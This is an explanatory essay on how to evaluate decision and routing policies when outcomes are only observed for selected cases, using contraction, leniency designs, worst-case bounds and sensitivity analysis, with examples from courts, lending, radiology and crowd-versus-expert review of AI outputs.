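Logs sometimes contain unplanned randomness. Many workplaces assign cases by rota or to whoever is free, and the people who receive them make different choices. The economist Emily Leslie and co-authors describe a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received convicted defendants at random. Imprisonment rates ranged from 33.6% for the most lenient judge to 57.7% for the harshest.

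Researchers who study bail and lending use such differences to deal with the *selective labels problem*, in which a decision determines whether the outcome becomes known. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a microlending company. The company had repayment data only for applicants its loan officers had approved, so nobody could tell whether an AI system was right to approve the others. Expert verdicts are missing in the same way for items that nobody escalated.

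*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced a technique called *contraction* for comparing an algorithm with human decision-makers on such data. Suppose judges are assigned defendants at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 18 of them reoffend. A stricter judge releases 80 out of 100, and 14 reoffend. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and marks the ten riskiest for detention. Six of those ten reoffended, so detaining them would leave 80 released and 12 reoffending, two fewer than under the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison is fair even if the judges noticed things that weren't in the file, because both judges started with equivalent groups of defendants.

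Contraction requires random assignment and decision-makers who differ a good deal. It can't evaluate a release rate above the most lenient judge's, and it assumes the algorithm would also have detained the ten people that judge detained. In an oversight scheme, the supervisor who sends the most items to experts corresponds to the most lenient judge. An AI router could select a subset of that supervisor's escalated items, and the company could count how many crowd errors the router catches with a smaller expert budget. This compares ways of routing and doesn't show whether experts judge better than the crowd.

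A *leniency design* does address that question. Suppose two supervisors get random queues. One sends 30% of items to experts and the other 20%, and the final judgments are right on 92.0% and 90.9% of their items. The extra tenth of items that the first supervisor escalated raised accuracy by 1.1 points, so the experts' lead on those items is

(92.0 − 90.9) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 11 points.

For this to hold, the supervisors must affect accuracy only through their choice of who judges. A supervisor who also writes helpful notes for the raters breaks that condition. The first supervisor must also escalate everything the second would, a condition called *monotonicity*. The method also needs a lot of data, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies the chance error by ten. An 80% chance of detecting an 11-point lead takes about 10,000 items per supervisor, all of them in the answer key. *Learning with Selectively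 Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses similar reasoning to analyse selective labels and treats contraction as a heuristic.

Monotonicity is doubtful when supervisors differ in skill. Suppose the first supervisor picks 300 of 1,000 items at random, while the second picks 200 that are all hard. With the accuracies in the 1,000-item example, the first ends up with 89.9% of judgments correct and the second with 92.0%. The formula then puts the experts 21 points behind the crowd, although they are more accurate on both easy and hard items.

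Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found this kind of variation in skill among radiologists in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022). Patients reached the radiologists more or less at random, yet the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. They should have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in how readily they diagnosed it. A company can run the same check on its supervisors. In the example, the first supervisor escalates more items than the second but leaves more crowd errors uncorrected (84 compared with 40), which is a sign that the analyst should not use the formula.

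Differences between supervisors don't help with items that all of them pass. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that we can't assume every case has a reasonable chance of getting a label, because the people making these decisions are themselves predicting the outcome. One response is to treat the consensus as the missing label, so that if every supervisor passes a certain kind of item, the analyst assumes the crowd judged it correctly. This would be risky for items such as a popular medical myth, which most of the crowd gets wrong.

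### Worst cases

Often the company has one answer per item and no scores, and a single person decided where each item went. That person probably noticed things that the log doesn't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only ranges for such cases. Its exact estimates require overlap and scores that are missing at random, given what was recorded.

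The worst-case reasoning used for skipped items is of little use here. In the 1,000-item example, the experts' accuracy over all items could be anywhere from 20.6% to 96.6% and the crowd's from 70.8% to 94.8%, so the experts' lead could be anywhere from −74.2 to +25.8 points. For any routed log, this range is exactly 100 points wide and includes zero, because every item lacks one of its two potential outcomes.

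Two mild assumptions narrow the possible range of the experts' lead on flagged items much more than extra data would. The experts were right on 86.0% of these items. If the questions are yes-or-no and the crowd would have done at least as well as a coin flip, the experts' lead is at most 36 points. If the flagged items are no easier for the crowd than the unflagged ones, the crowd would have got at most 93.2% right, so the lead is at least −7.2 points, which is the raw gap. The raw gap is therefore the lowest possible value of the experts' lead on flagged items when the router picks out items the crowd finds hard. If experts have the higher raw score under such a router, and the answer key is sound, their real lead on those items is at least as large as the raw gap.

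Worst-case ranges are more useful for evaluating a new router. Suppose the new router would send 40 of the unflagged items to experts and 40 of the flagged items to the crowd, and leave the other 920 where they were. The log has the results for those 920, so the new router's accuracy must fall within an 8-point range. If the crowd's verdicts on flagged items are also on file, only 40 results are missing and the range shrinks to 4 points. That is still wider than the 3.4 points that routing gained over the crowd alone, so the company could rule out a terrible router but could seldom tell which of two good ones is better.

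D'Amour, discussing a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that data from two existing policies can narrow such a range further. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to a strict or a permissive policy, and an AI system would approve 70% of all applicants. The table shows what the lender knows about that 70%.

| Policy | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Outcome unknown |
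|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 28% |
| Permissive | 38% | 9% | 23% |
| Best of both | 40% | 9% | 21% |

The last row takes the repayments from the strict policy and the defaults from the permissive one. Nobody can both repay and default on the same loan, so there is no double counting. The lender can't add up all four figures, because the two policies may have approved many of the same kinds of applicant.

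### How strong a hidden influence would have to be

A worst-case analysis gives absurd possibilities the same weight as plausible ones. A *sensitivity analysis* instead calculates how large an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. People can then debate whether an influence that large is plausible.

Suppose an analyst has the difficulty label that is right 80% of the time. If the crowd did as well on flagged items as on unflagged ones with the same label, it would have got 91.0% of the flagged items right, so the experts' 86.0% looks 5.0 points worse. The analyst might then conclude that experts do worse than the crowd on flagged items, even after adjusting for difficulty.

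Now suppose that some items have a trait that the log doesn't record, such as an unusual drug name, and that it makes them harder for the crowd. The adjusted comparison is then biased against the experts by

(drop in the crowd's accuracy caused by the trait) × (extra share of flagged items that have it),

where the extra share is measured against unflagged items with the same label. The conclusion is overturned when this product exceeds 5.0 points.

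| The trait lowers the crowd's accuracy by | Extra share of flagged items needed to overturn the result |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 points |
| 20 points | 25 points |
| 35 points | 14 points |
| 50 points | 10 points |

In the invented data, the trait is being truly hard, which lowers the crowd's score by 35 points. The router would only have to make such items 14 points more common among the flagged ones, and it actually makes them 55 points more common. An analyst can't see the actual figure in the log but knows the router was built to find hard items, so 14 points should look easy to reach.

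Analysts often judge whether a hidden influence could plausibly overturn a result by comparing it with one they recorded. This comparison is reasonable only if they have already recorded the main things the router used. Here it would mislead them, because the difficulty label is a poor measure of difficulty and the router has a better one. Adjusting for the label lowered the crowd's expected accuracy on flagged items by 2.2 points, from 93.2% to 91.0%. Whatever the label missed would need more than twice that effect to overturn the result, and it has nearly nine times that effect.

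*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, turns such limits into ranges. The analyst states how far outcomes could differ between selected and unselected cases that look the same in the records, then reports every result consistent with that limit. If flagged items could be 0 to 20 points harder for the crowd than unflagged items with the same label, the experts' lead on flagged items is between −5.0 and +15.0 points. This range includes the true lead of 14.3 points, but with a limit of 10 points it would have run from −5.0 to +5.0 and excluded it.

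Companies that check AI outputs can usually have an old output judged again. Courts and lenders can't redo their decisions this way. A judge, for example, can't go back and release a defendant who spent the last year in jail. If a company kept its flagged items, it can give a random sample of 100 to crowd raters who don't know the items' history. This costs as much as ten expert judgments and estimates the crowd's accuracy on flagged items to within about 9 percentage points, without assuming anything about what information the router had.
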